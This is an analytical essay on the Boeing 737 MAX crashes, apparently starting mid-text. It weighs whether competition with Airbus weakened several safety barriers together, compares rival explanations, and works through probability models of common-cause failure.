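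- In May 2015 Boeing found that the alert could appear alongside a flag meaning that a vane was sending no valid data. Collins fixed this in July by making the software check that the indicator was showing before it displayed the alert, which tied the two together again.
- Boeing tested the fix, found that it solved the problem with the flag, and closed the report on 29 July 2015.

Nobody at Boeing seems to have noticed the side effect until August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. Nothing in this history points to haste. It looks like an ordinary software error, in which fixing one fault caused another and the test covered only the first.

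Boeing's later decisions are harder to excuse. Its staff reviewed the fault, concluded that it did not affect safety, and put off the repair until a software update planned for 2020, when the longer MAX 10 was due. An authorized representative agreed. On 5 October 2017 an employee argued that pilots needed a bulletin "to let them know what they may be missing". A colleague preferred a less formal notice to airlines, because no crew procedure depended on the alert. Boeing sent neither and did not tell the FAA. When Lion Air 610 crashed, about 200 MAXs were flying with an alert that could not appear. Hamilton told Congress he was not sure why Boeing had not informed its customers.

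According to FlightGlobal, Boeing said its engineers had judged the fault harmless and left it for the next planned update. The company also argued that the alert was supplementary, and that pilots were supposed to act on the airspeed and altitude warnings instead. A Boeing safety board agreed in December 2018, and an FAA board reached the same view by February 2019. Dan Elwell, then the acting head of the FAA, said that the safety rules did not require the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design, it had to work on every MAX Boeing built. Boeing had therefore knowingly delivered aircraft that did not match their certificate. In November 2021, three members of the House committee were still asking the FAA whether the representative who had agreed to the delay could act on its behalf (DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton, 2021).

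KNKT found that the absence of the alert significantly reduced the crew's awareness of what was happening. Boeing was right in a narrow sense, since the alert would not have stopped MCAS and no checklist began with it, but a warning can help a crew diagnose a fault without telling them what to do.

The repair took a little over three months, although Boeing had been willing to leave it for nearly three years. Boeing sent Collins revised requirements on 14 November 2018, and the FAA certified the new software on 25 February 2019. The records link the original delay to the timetable for software updates and contain no mention of Airbus or delivery targets. Boeing seems to have waited because it thought the alert was unimportant and a separate update would be a nuisance.

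### What Boeing and the FAA told pilots

The response to Lion Air 610 was the last chance to prevent the second crash. On 6 November 2018, eight days after the first crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on false angle-of-attack (AOA) readings. It described the repeated nose-down movements and told crews to use the cutout switches, as in the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. It also listed nine possible symptoms, including the AOA Disagree alert "if the AOA indicator option is installed". Airlines learned from that phrase that the alert did not work on aircraft without the option.

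The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day with much the same advice, warning that repeated nose-down commands could lead to "possible impact with terrain". Neither document named MCAS. The FAA's draft had named it, but according to The New York Times a manager had the reference removed at the last minute. Stephen Dickson, later head of the FAA, confirmed the removal and said that an unfamiliar name might confuse a crew in an emergency, when recognising a runaway stabilizer mattered more than troubleshooting MCAS.

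Pilots have only a few seconds to act, but the directive was the main chance to prepare them beforehand. Endsley told the House committee that the long list of symptoms did not help pilots identify an MCAS failure, which looked different from the runaway they knew. She also objected that the directive required no training.

Boeing named MCAS on 10 November in a message to airlines, many of which had been asking for more information. On 27 November its officials met the Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines pilots. One official said a single fault could not make MCAS fail, because a trained pilot was part of the system. An official also expected a software fix in about six weeks. A union representative replied that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

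### The estimate of 15 crashes

On 3 December 2018 the FAA estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, the fleet would have a little over 15 fatal crashes during its life, with more than 2,900 deaths. For this estimate, the FAA assumed that the emergency directive was already in force.

The calculation used the FAA's standard method for assessing the risk of a known fault across a fleet. It assumed 4,800 aircraft with a 30-year life. It also assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false MCAS activation, and that a crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft.

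The committee described this as one crash every two years. That is the average over 30 years, though, and in late 2018 the fleet was still small. A rough calculation from the same figures shows why the FAA may have found the short-term risk tolerable. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, the rate would be:

15 crashes / (4,800 aircraft × 30 years) = about 1 crash per 9,600 aircraft-years

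The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. If an average of 375 MAXs flew during the eight months between the directive and the fix, they would accumulate 250 aircraft-years:

250 / 9,600 = about 0.026, or 1 chance in 40 of another crash

A 1-in-40 chance of losing an airliner before July 2019 is high by the standards of modern aviation, but it is very different from expecting 15 crashes over the life of the fleet. Both figures depended heavily on the assumption that one crew in 100 would fail. If one in 10 had failed, the estimate would have been about 150 crashes, with a nearly one-in-four chance of one before July 2019.

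The FAA had little evidence for the lower figure. Of the two crews that had met the fault by then, one had crashed and the other had reportedly needed help from a third pilot. Those crews had not seen the directive, so later ones could be expected to do better, but nobody had tested how much better. The FAA also seems not to have known that the test pilot took ten seconds to react in 2012.

### Why the MAX kept flying

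A review board in the FAA's Seattle certification office saw the estimate on 11 December. The agency would not tell the House committee who else knew of it. Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said he knew the method but not the details of this analysis.

Dickson told the committee in December 2019 that the FAA had not really known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made the estimate. He later wrote, however, that after the accident the FAA knew a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down, and that by the time of the directive it had decided to require a design change. The agency therefore treated the directive as a temporary measure while Boeing rewrote the software.

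Bahrami defended this approach by saying that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA relies on them to do certain things. The procedure already existed, and the crew of flight 043 had shown that the cutout switches could stop MCAS. On 14 February 2019 he briefed DeFazio and Larsen, who chaired the House committee and its aviation subcommittee. According to the committee, the FAA described the accident as a "one-off" and put most of the blame on the pilots.

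By then the FAA had more reason to doubt the original certification. On 17 December Boeing had shown it that some of the MCAS failure analysis had not been repeated after the 2016 redesign. Boeing had also identified false data from a single vane as a possible failure, but left it out of that analysis on engineering judgement. Boeing concluded that none of this broke any rule. The FAA's Boeing oversight office began its own review in January and also found no breach in its draft report of 8 February, which the FAA never finished. Both reviews covered compliance with the regulations, which did not settle whether the MAX was safe to fly in the meantime.

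Work on pilot training for the revised MCAS was also slow. On 30 January 2019, Boeing proposed Level A, the lowest level of training. The FAA agreed on 1 March to evaluate the proposal but doubted that it was suitable, because Level A is only for changes that remain safe if pilots forget what they have read. It scheduled simulator tests for 13 March, but the Ethiopian Airlines crash happened on 10 March.

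Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the two accidents and cut production only in April 2019, after the worldwide grounding. It had an obvious commercial reason to keep the aircraft flying, since a voluntary halt would have stopped its deliveries while Airbus continued to deliver. It is reasonable to suspect that this influenced Boeing's advice, but no published document shows Boeing or the FAA citing schedule or competition as a reason to keep the MAX in service. Their recorded reasons were that pilots already had a procedure and that a fix was coming. The first reason relied on the same assumption as the original hazard rating, that crews would quickly recognise and stop a false activation. The Lion Air 610 accident had already given both organisations grounds to question that assumption.

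## Was competition the cause these failures shared?

A common cause is one condition that makes several barriers more likely to fail. Competition with Airbus was a common cause only if the A320neo made at least two of the four barriers more likely to fail. Evidence that Boeing was racing Airbus, or that people at Boeing felt rushed, does not establish this.

Competition was a common cause of these failures if several safety barriers would have been stronger on a re-engined 737 that Boeing developed at its own pace. That aircraft would have had the same short landing gear and the same tendency to pitch up, but no rival would have been taking orders for delivery in 2016. Asking what would have happened if Airbus had never launched the neo explains very little. Boeing would probably have sold the 737 NG for a few more years and then replaced it with a new aircraft, so there would have been no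 MAX and no MCAS. By that test, high oil prices were also a cause, since they were a large part of why airlines wanted the neo.

### Grading the four barriers

The strength of the evidence varies widely between barriers. A link to competition is documented if a record from the time, or testimony from someone involved, connects a commercial goal to the weakening of the barrier. It is plausible if the goal was present and would explain the decision, but no record or testimony connects the two. It is weak if little except motive supports it, or if another explanation fits better.

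Competitive pressure plausibly contributed to the failures in the design and its hazard analysis. Larcker and Tayan report that engineers produced drawings at about twice the normal pace, and that one of them remembered constant talk of what a single day's delay would cost. In *The Boeing 737 MAX*, a paper on engineering ethics, Herkert, Borenstein and Miller (2020) report that Adam Dickson, a former Boeing engineer, described pressure on certification staff to treat changes to the MAX as minor. Another engineer, Curtis Ewbank, filed an internal complaint in 2019 that managers had blocked a system that might have detected faulty vane readings. Ewbank complained only after the crashes, but his account is consistent with Boeing's rejection of synthetic airspeed in 2013. None of this evidence concerns the most important decision, which was to let MCAS rely on one of the aircraft's two vanes.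 The engineers who discussed that reliance gave technical reasons for not changing it. With another year, they might have caught the mistake, or they might have reached the same conclusion.

The link to competition is documented for the failures in pilot information and training. Boeing's contract with Southwest required it to compensate the airline if the MAX needed simulator training, and Boeing employees wrote that the goal of avoiding such training was a reason to play down MCAS. It is less certain how much of that goal came from competition with Airbus, because 737 airlines had wanted new models to be similar to older ones before the A320neo made it riskier for Boeing to refuse them.

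The link between competition and the certification failures is documented for what Boeing asked of the FAA, but weak for the FAA's own lapses. Boeing's 2012 presentation on crew alerts cited cost and schedule, and its 2013 plan to describe MCAS as part of the speed trim system was meant to limit certification work. Within the FAA, offices did not tell each other what they knew, and most of the delegation rules were older than the Airbus A320neo.

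The link between competition and the response to the Lion Air 610 crash is weak. Boeing had deliveries to protect, but the recorded reasons for keeping the MAX in service were about pilots and an upcoming software fix.

Most of the documented links between competition and these failures involve Boeing's promise that NG pilots would need no simulator training. That promise affected the cockpit displays, the manuals, the request for an exception on crew alerts and the way Boeing described MCAS to regulators. Even after the first crash, Boeing proposed the lowest level of training for the revised software. The promise is therefore a more likely common cause than the delivery date. But even without competition from the Airbus A320neo, Boeing would have wanted a re-engined 737 to be like the old one, so competition strengthened an existing incentive.

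### The merger and the money

The best-known rival explanation is that Boeing's culture changed after it bought McDonnell Douglas, its main American competitor, in 1997. Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president and later its chief executive. He said he had intended to change Boeing's culture "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago, and an engineer quoted by Larcker and Tayan said it had been easier to voice reservations in person than to call a manager 1,500 miles away.

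Peter Robison, a Bloomberg journalist, made the merger the starting point of *Flying Blind* (2021). Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas programme, summarises the book as a story of power passing from engineers to financial managers, with the MAX as the worst result. The South China Morning Post review describes a company that managers hollowed out in pursuit of profit. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, also blames a turn towards shareholders, which he dates to the late 20th century in *Boeing, the 737 MAX Crisis and Aviation Safety* (2025).

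McMillan (2024), in *The Transformation of Boeing from Technological Leadership to Financial Engineering and Decline*, puts Boeing's share buybacks at more than $43 billion since 2009, with the pace rising from 2013. Buybacks return cash to shareholders, so Boeing could not use that money for anything else. McMillan quotes Robison's figure that almost 80% of Boeing's free cash went to buybacks between 2013 and 2018.

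The total is about three or four times the outside estimates of what a new aircraft would have cost, so it is hard to argue that Boeing was too poor to engineer the MAX properly. But the buybacks are a limited explanation, because they accelerated two years after Boeing decided to re-engine, and comparing two vanes already on the aircraft would have cost very little. The story of financiers replacing engineers doesn't fit every date either. Muilenburg, an engineer by training, became chief executive in July 2015, before the MCAS redesign, and still held the job during both crashes.

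The evidence about Boeing's board is stronger. It had no safety committee, did not regularly discuss safety and had no channel for safety complaints. One director told an interviewer, "Safety was just a given." Such a board would have been badly placed to notice trouble with any aircraft, even without competition from Airbus.

This explanation is also hard to separate from competition. Boeing sold about seven in ten airliners in the early 1990s, according to Larcker and Tayan, but by the end of the decade it was winning fewer than half of new orders. A company may turn to financial discipline because it is losing its lead. If Boeing did, competition would have shaped its culture over 20 years, but that claim is much looser and harder to test than one about the neo.

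### Regulators, engineers and pilots

Weak regulation has an equally long history. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), which uses the MAX as one of its cases, traces the design to competitive pressure but also argues that decades of successful collaboration had let trust between Boeing and the FAA replace independent checks. That trust would have built up without the A320neo. The University of Montpellier's *Networks and Wings* adds that Boeing's political ties may have sped up the approval, but treats them as one factor among several.

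Ordinary engineering error could explain these failures without anyone having acted in bad faith. Herkert and colleagues list four decisions in the MAX case: to move the engines, to mask the effect with MCAS, to rely on one vane and to leave pilots uninformed. They think the first three arguably reflect fundamental errors of engineering judgement. They also discuss the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a disaster that nobody seems responsible for it. They reject this as an excuse because some of the decisions were so misguided that a competent engineer should have seen the implications without knowing the whole picture.

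In *Repentance as Rebuke*, Dekker, Layson and Woods (2022) are more sympathetic to engineers, who must make uncertain judgements about complex systems from ambiguous test results. The MCAS records partly support both views. The weakness of relying on a single vane was clear enough that an engineer asked about it in 2015. The ten-second reaction in the simulator was harder to interpret, because it came from one pilot facing a slightly different fault.

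Boeing's documented mistakes mostly favoured fewer changes and less scrutiny, as one would expect if a commercial goal were influencing close decisions. If error were the whole explanation, some mistakes should have added training that pilots did not need or warnings that nobody used. However, overcautious mistakes do not cause crashes or prompt congressional investigations, so they are less likely to be documented. The pattern is still some evidence for commercial pressure, but less than it first appears.

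A fourth explanation blames parties outside Boeing and the FAA. William Langewiesche, a journalist and pilot, argued in 2019 that inexperienced crews were the deciding factor, and blamed cost-cutting airlines and lax regulators in their countries. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an Airbus on the Hudson River in 2009, replied that the design of MCAS was "a death trap". He had flown both accident sequences in a simulator, and said they first looked like problems with airspeed and altitude, which hid what MCAS was doing. Even if Langewiesche is right about why the crews failed to save the aircraft, he has not explained why the safeguards that should have spared them the emergency were missing.

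Applying the same grades to the three explanations that remain, alongside competition, gives this:

| Barrier | Competition with the neo | Boeing's financial culture | Weak regulation | Engineering error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and hazard analysis | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Documented |
| Informed and trained pilots | Documented | Plausible | Documented | Plausible |
| Independent certification | Documented for Boeing's requests, weak for the FAA's lapses | Weak | Documented | Plausible |
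| Response to the first accident | Weak | Plausible | Documented | Documented |

Weak regulation explains failures in more barriers than competition does. But it leaves a large gap, because it explains why nobody stopped Boeing from playing down MCAS but not why Boeing wanted to. Boeing's commercial goals explain that. The grades are also biased towards causes that leave written records. Auditors write reports about regulators, whereas few engineers would write down that they had skipped a test because Airbus was ahead.

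### Airbus, the 787 and NASA

Airbus competed in the same market, also put new engines on an old design, and delivered its plane before Boeing did, without any crashes of this kind. Competition alone was therefore not enough to cause the crashes. But the A320 was taller and needed no MCAS, and it had three angle-of-attack vanes where the 737 had two. Airbus had also moved first and set its own schedule, while Boeing had to catch up. This suggests that competition was dangerous in combination with an airframe that had no room for bigger engines.

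The 787's battery failures show that certification could go wrong without competition from the A320neo. The FAA grounded the 787 in the same month that two batteries failed, although nobody had died, but it let the MAX fly for more than four months after the Lion Air 610 crash killed 189 people. Boeing had a great deal of money at stake both times, so commercial pressure does not easily explain the difference. The pilots' role might explain it, because Boeing and the FAA believed that any trained crew could stop MCAS with two switches, whereas no crew could have stopped a battery fire that way.

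Organisations without commercial rivals have made similar mistakes. *Employee Grievance Redressal and Corporate Ethics*, a paper on how companies deal with employees' warnings, groups the MAX with the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Ford Pinto and General Motors' faulty ignition switches. It finds poor communication and neglected safety concerns in all of them. The carmakers had competitors, but NASA was not competing with another shuttle. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made Challenger's boosters, warned of potentially catastrophic flaws in them six months before the launch. On the eve of the launch, he and others argued for a delay but were overruled. Competition is only one source of deadlines, and the others can also lead managers to overrule engineers.

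The industry's safety record counts against any general claim that competition makes airliners dangerous. Flying became safer through the 1990s and 2000s while Boeing and Airbus competed for market share. Even the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in a report harshly critical of Boeing, refers to "significant advances in aviation safety over the last two decades". Larcker and Tayan put the US rate at less than one fatal accident in 45 million flights.

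Competition also gives manufacturers a reason to be careful. Boeing paid airlines $8.3 billion in compensation for the grounding, and customers canceled hundreds of orders. But these losses came years after the decisions that led to them, and most of the people working to a deadline never bear them. The falling accident rate is not conclusive either, since better engines, navigation and training could have outweighed some harm from competition. Still, because the rivalry was there all along, it cannot by itself explain why these two aircraft crashed when they did.

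### What Congress changed, and changed back

Events since the crashes give a rough test, because Congress strengthened some of the barriers while Boeing kept competing with Airbus. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law in December 2020. It limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside audits of AI companies. It also required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that act on the flight controls without a command from the crew, as MCAS did.

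After 27 December 2022, the law also barred the FAA from approving any airliner without a modern crew alerting system. Boeing had expected approval for the MAX 7 and the MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions, before then, but it was running late. It argued that pilots would be safer with the same alerts on every MAX, and its chief executive, David Calhoun, said in July 2022 that it might have to cancel the MAX 10. That December, Congress exempted both aircraft from the deadline.

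Congress's decision to relax the alerting rule for two new MAX models is the clearest case since the crashes of commercial pressure weakening a safety barrier. Boeing again argued for keeping its cockpits alike, which had helped it win an exception from the FAA in 2014, and threatened to cancel the MAX 10, which it needed to compete with the A321neo. In return, Congress required the MAX 10 to have an improved AOA system and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, and Boeing had to provide both for the MAXs already in service. The original rule would have done nothing for those older aircraft, so the compromise may have been better for safety.

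The retrofit was also slow because its deadlines ran from the approval of the MAX 10, so every delay to that aircraft delayed the safety changes to the others. According to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026), newly certificated 737s must have the changes from October 2027, and existing MAXs by October 2029, more than ten years after the Ethiopian crash.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel filling the space for an exit the airline did not need, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 that had left Portland, Oregon, minutes earlier. Nobody died. The NTSB found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Renton had opened the plug so that others could repair some rivets, and because nobody recorded this, no inspector checked that the bolts had gone back in.

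In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the FAA, whose audits had not made Boeing correct repeated lapses in the same process. Workers had told investigators they felt pressure to work too fast.

The launch race of 2011 is a poor explanation for bolts that went missing in 2023. Hopkins (2025), in *What's wrong with Boeing's approach to culture change*, attributes the crashes to poor engineering design and the blowout to a manufacturing defect. When one company produces both kinds of failure, a company-wide weakness becomes more likely. Versprille (2024), in *Boeing's mid-air blowout no surprise considering company's safety culture*, reports that De Luis, who sat on an expert panel that reviewed Boeing's safety culture for the FAA, said the blowout was no surprise. He had lost a sister on the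 Ethiopian flight, but the panel as a whole was also critical. AIHS's *How Boeing's organisational failures contributed to 737 MAX crashes* (2024) reports that it found a disconnect between senior managers and everyone else on safety culture.

By then Boeing had already created a board safety committee and made its engineers report to the chief engineer, but these reforms, aimed at the earlier failure, had not prevented a new one. In 2025 the company launched a campaign around five new values, which Hopkins thinks is misdirected because he believes culture follows from structure. In his view, quality inspectors should answer to an executive in charge of quality instead of local business managers, and every employee who reports a concern should get a written reply. Employees had complained that their reports disappeared, and Pierson had said much the same of his letters in 2019.

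The FAA responded much better to the blowout than to Lion Air 610, grounding 171 MAX 9s the next day. It may have learned from 2019, but it had also acted quickly on the 787 in 2013. In both the blowout and the 787 case, hardware had failed and the FAA could not rely on the crew to handle the problem. That makes it more likely that the MAX kept flying in 2018 because of misplaced confidence in pilots, more than concern for Boeing's sales.

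### The MAX 7 and the MAX 10

In December 2023 Boeing asked the FAA to approve the MAX 7 before fixing an engine anti-ice system that could overheat and damage the engine's casing. Boeing withdrew the request a few weeks after the blowout. The FAA certified the aircraft in August 2026, after nearly eight years of difficulties (Werner, 2026, *Boeing's Smallest 737 Max Variant Finally Achieves FAA Certification*).

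Certification of the MAX 10 followed on 20 October 2026, after almost 1,000 test flights and more than 2,000 flight hours. Boeing had unveiled the aircraft nearly a decade earlier, whereas the first MAX went from launch to certification in less than six years. A long delay does not prove careful scrutiny, and Boeing caused part of this one. But Ryan counts 1,555 orders for the MAX 10, more than 30% of the MAX family's outstanding orders, so Boeing had a strong reason to want it certified sooner. Ryan calls it the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law, though Congress had already exempted it from the crew-alert requirement.

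It is harder to assess the FAA's conclusion, shortly before the approval, that a software fault affecting some missed approaches, in which pilots break off a landing, was not a safety concern. Boeing made a similar judgement about the AOA Disagree alert in 2017 without telling the FAA, but this time the regulator knew of the fault and made the decision itself. A photograph with Associated Press' *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) shows the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, then presenting the certificate to Boeing staff at the company's Everett factory. The setting was odd for a regulator keen to look independent, but a ceremony held after the decision is weak evidence of how the FAA reached it.

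Boeing still sees Airbus as its competitor. Boeing (2026) advertised the MAX 10 as having the lowest cost per seat of any single-aisle airliner in service and 365 nautical miles more range than its competitors without extra fuel tanks. It also pointed to the design the aircraft shares with the rest of its family.

### The production limit

The strongest pressure on Boeing now is to build aircraft it has already sold. Corry (2026), in *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate*, reports that the company has a backlog of 4,870 MAXs, aims to build 63 a month in the long term and is studying rates of up to 70. "Demand is not our issue," Stephanie Pope, who runs the commercial aircraft division, told reporters in July.

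After the blowout, the FAA capped MAX production at 38 a month, which Catchpole and Shepardson (2026), in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*, call unprecedented. The FAA raised the limit in stages and allowed 47 a month from May 2026. Pope said Boeing would use its own safety risk assessment to decide when it was ready to build 52 a month, its target for 2027 according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. Boeing has found even 47 difficult, which its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, blamed on slow wing production, according to Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*.

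Boeing has also opened a new 737 assembly line at its Everett factory. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026), in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, reported on 23 November that the FAA had added the 737 to the factory's production certificate. They also reported that Boeing could not deliver aircraft from the new line or speed up production until it had completed an FAA audit. In 2018, Boeing alone decided to keep building 52 aircraft a month while unfinished ones were parked outside its Renton factory.

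## How much does a shared cause raise the chance that every barrier fails?

A fault reaches passengers only if it gets past every barrier, so the risk to them depends on the chance that all the barriers fail on the same aircraft. Competition with Airbus probably weakened some of the MAX's barriers together, though the evidence is much stronger for pilot training than for the response to the first crash. A short probability calculation shows why weakening several barriers together is much worse than weakening them one at a time.

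### The chain rule

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the chance of the other, as with two throws of a die. The chance of B given that A has happened is called the conditional probability P(B | A), and A and B are independent when P(B | A) = P(B).

To find the chance that four barriers all fail, multiply like this:

P(all fail) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails | 1 failed) × P(3 fails | 1 and 2 failed) × P(4 fails | 1, 2 and 3 failed)

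This is the chain rule, and it holds however the barriers affect one another. The common mistake is to multiply the four barriers' average failure rates. That works only if the barriers are independent, meaning that one barrier's failure doesn't change the chance that the next one fails.

Rausand's lecture slides, *Risk Assessment*, distinguish positive dependence, where one failure makes another more likely, from negative dependence, where it makes another less likely. Barriers would be negatively dependent if, for example, engineers who knew that pilots would get no training fitted a second vane to compensate. Rausand thinks positive dependence is usually more relevant in risk analysis.

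Boeing's hazard analysis multiplied the chance that MCAS would fail by the one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the outer part of its flight envelope. The two are probably almost unrelated when a fault begins. But MCAS could activate repeatedly, and if the pilot did not fully undo the first activation, the aircraft would be closer to the edge of the envelope when the next one began, so one in 1,000 could be far too low by then.

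### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers, since nobody has measured how often such barriers fail. It has 10,000 airliner programmes, each with four barriers. A barrier fails if it would not stop a serious fault, and each one fails in 10% of programmes. If they fail independently, all four fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of programmes, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose that 20% of the programmes are under high commercial pressure and that each barrier fails 40% of the time in those. In the other 80%, each barrier fails 2.5% of the time. The average failure rate has not changed:

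0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10

The chance that all four fail has changed a great deal:

0.2 × 0.4⁴ + 0.8 × 0.025⁴ = 0.00512 + 0.0000003 ≈ 0.00512

All four barriers now fail in 0.512% of programmes, or one in 195, about 51 times as often as before. Nearly all of these are high-pressure programmes. Someone who inspected one type of barrier at a time would not notice the change, because each type would still fail in 1,000 of the 10,000 programmes.

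Within each group the barriers are still independent. They are linked only because an observer does not know which group a programme belongs to, and each failure is evidence about that:

| Barriers already known to have failed | Chance that the programme is under high pressure | Chance that the next barrier fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.100 |
| One | 80% | 0.325 |
| Two | 98.5% | 0.394 |
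| Three | 99.9% | 0.400 |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.00512 again, as the chain rule requires. Multiplying the averages amounts to using 0.100 in every row.

Both versions have 4,000 failed barriers among the 10,000 programmes, but the shared cause concentrates them in fewer programmes. The share of programmes with at least one failed barrier drops from 34% to 25%. An industry with a shared cause could therefore have more programmes with no failed barriers and still have far more disasters.

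The figure of 51 depends heavily on the assumptions. If high pressure raised each barrier's failure rate only to 20%, and the rate in other programmes were 7.5% to keep the same average, all four would fail together about 3.5 times as often as independent barriers would. If the four barriers always failed together, they would do so in 10% of programmes, 1,000 times as often as independent barriers would.

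The increase also depends on how many barriers the pressure reaches. If it affects only some of them and the rest fail 10% of the time regardless, all four fail together 3.25 times as often as they would independently when two are affected, and 12.8 times as often when three are. The evidence that competition reached all four of the MAX's barriers is uneven, so a better starting point for Boeing is a multiplier closer to 3 than to the 51 that applies when all four are affected.

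### When one barrier relies on another

Barriers can also fail together without any outside pressure if one relies on another. Boeing rated a false MCAS activation as tolerable because it assumed that pilots would quickly stop it, but then did not tell pilots about MCAS. The safety of the design depended directly on the pilots' response, so anything that weakened that response also weakened the design.

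Hazard ratings determine the requirements for crew procedures and training as well as for equipment, according to the NTSB. The assumption that pilots would cope produced a "major" rating, which in turn determined how much Boeing had to do to help them cope. The aviation website AirlineRatings reported that KNKT had concluded that the assumptions about crews were incorrect and inconsistent with the rating.

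Certification also depended on the design barrier, because the FAA learned about the aircraft mainly from Boeing. A regulator who works from an incomplete hazard analysis is likely to repeat the mistakes in it.

One way to tell direct dependence from a common cause is to ask what happens when a single barrier is repaired. In the worked example, better pilot training in a high-pressure programme would leave the other three barriers failing 40% of the time. On the MAX, better training would also have made the design safer, because the engineers' assumption about pilots would have been more accurate and the single vane less dangerous. Removing the commercial pressure would not necessarily have removed this direct dependence, because Boeing made the same assumptions about pilots on all its models.

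A shared cause can also weaken one barrier by weakening another that the first relies on. Commercial goals helped keep MCAS out of the manuals, but no record links them to the design's reliance on a single angle-of-attack vane. Competition could still have made the design less safe, without changing any engineering decision, if it reduced what pilots knew and the design relied on pilots.

Zio (2025) makes a similar distinction for hardware in lecture slides on risk assessment. In a common-cause failure, one root cause directly disables several components, as in the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant. In a cascading failure, components share a load, and when one fails the others must carry more. Zio's example is the 2003 blackout in the north-east of North America. Something like a cascade happened on the three flights with a faulty vane, where the design did not block the false reading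 and the crews had to deal with it alone.

The vane was also a common cause in its own right. The false reading that triggered MCAS also set off the alerts that made it harder to recognise. Boeing's simulator tests left those alerts out, so they were a test of

P(pilots fail | stabilizer moves)

but the accident crews faced

P(pilots fail | stabilizer moves, stick shaker sounds, instruments disagree)

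and the Lion Air crew had never heard of MCAS either. Nothing guarantees that these probabilities are close. The choice of pilots may have widened the gap, because test pilots fly the certification tests. KNKT noted that they normally have exceptional skill and know more about the aircraft's design than other pilots, although they train to imitate an average crew.

When one barrier depends directly on another, the remedy is to make the first work without the second. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended designs that remove or reduce hazards and rely as little as possible on the pilot. Boeing's revised software follows this approach by comparing readings from the two vanes, so crews are much less likely to have to rely on remembered training.

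### Swiss cheese and the beta factor

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, gave the best-known description of layered barriers. He compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, and a hazard causes an accident only when the holes line up. This explains why investigators so often find many failures, such as KNKT's nine contributing factors, and why removing any one of them might have prevented the accident.

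Reason's Swiss cheese model distinguishes the mistakes of pilots and other front-line staff from "latent conditions", the weaknesses that designers and managers create long before an accident. The picture of separate slices can suggest that holes line up by chance, but a single decision by designers or managers can open holes in several slices. Boeing's promise of no simulator training, for example, affected both the cockpit displays and the manuals. The model includes no numbers, so it cannot be used to estimate how much more often holes line up when they share a cause.

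Reactor engineers have had to put numbers on the problem because nuclear plants rely on duplicate equipment. In the simplest method, the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable every copy at once, and the rest are independent. If one component fails with probability q, then n copies all fail with a probability of roughly:

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

The first term covers the shared failures. It does not shrink as n grows, so extra copies soon stop helping. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference paper, says that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. Take a pump that fails 1% of the time, with β at 10%:

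- Two pumps both fail 0.108% of the time.
- Three pumps all fail 0.10007% of the time.
- A fourth pump makes almost no difference.

If the pumps failed independently, the third would have made total failure 100 times less likely. Jones concludes that no amount of redundancy can bring the chance of failure below the chance of a common-cause failure, and recommends using different kinds of components from different manufacturers, kept apart and without shared control or power.

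The four barriers in the worked example correspond to a β of about 5%, meaning that one in 20 of each barrier's failures comes from a cause that disables all four. Even that small share would make the four fail together about 50 times as often as they would if they were independent.

For nuclear plants, *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) uses a β of 2% to 20% within a system and 0.02% to 2% across a whole plant. The plant-wide range seems a better guide for barriers as different as a hazard analysis and a flight crew. If each barrier fails 10% of the time, a β of 0.02% makes joint failure 1.2 times as likely as it would be if the barriers were independent, and a β of 2% makes it 21 times as likely.

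These figures should not be applied to Boeing. People build and maintain reactor equipment, but the equipment itself does not respond to commercial pressure from a shared manager, as the people responsible for safety barriers can. The model is also crude, since β combines causes as different as a fire and a bad manual into one fraction and assumes that every shared cause disables everything. Commercial pressure is more likely to weaken barriers than to disable them, so the worked example with two groups of programmes is a closer match.

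### Why the MAX cannot supply the numbers

β is hard to estimate even for reactors. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails but very little about how often several fail together. For the barriers around an airliner, they have little information about either rate.

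The MAX case cannot show how much a shared cause raises the chance that every barrier fails. People study it because its barriers failed, and every barrier fails in a disaster, whether the cause was shared or the company was unlucky. The MAX's four failures therefore do not favour either explanation.

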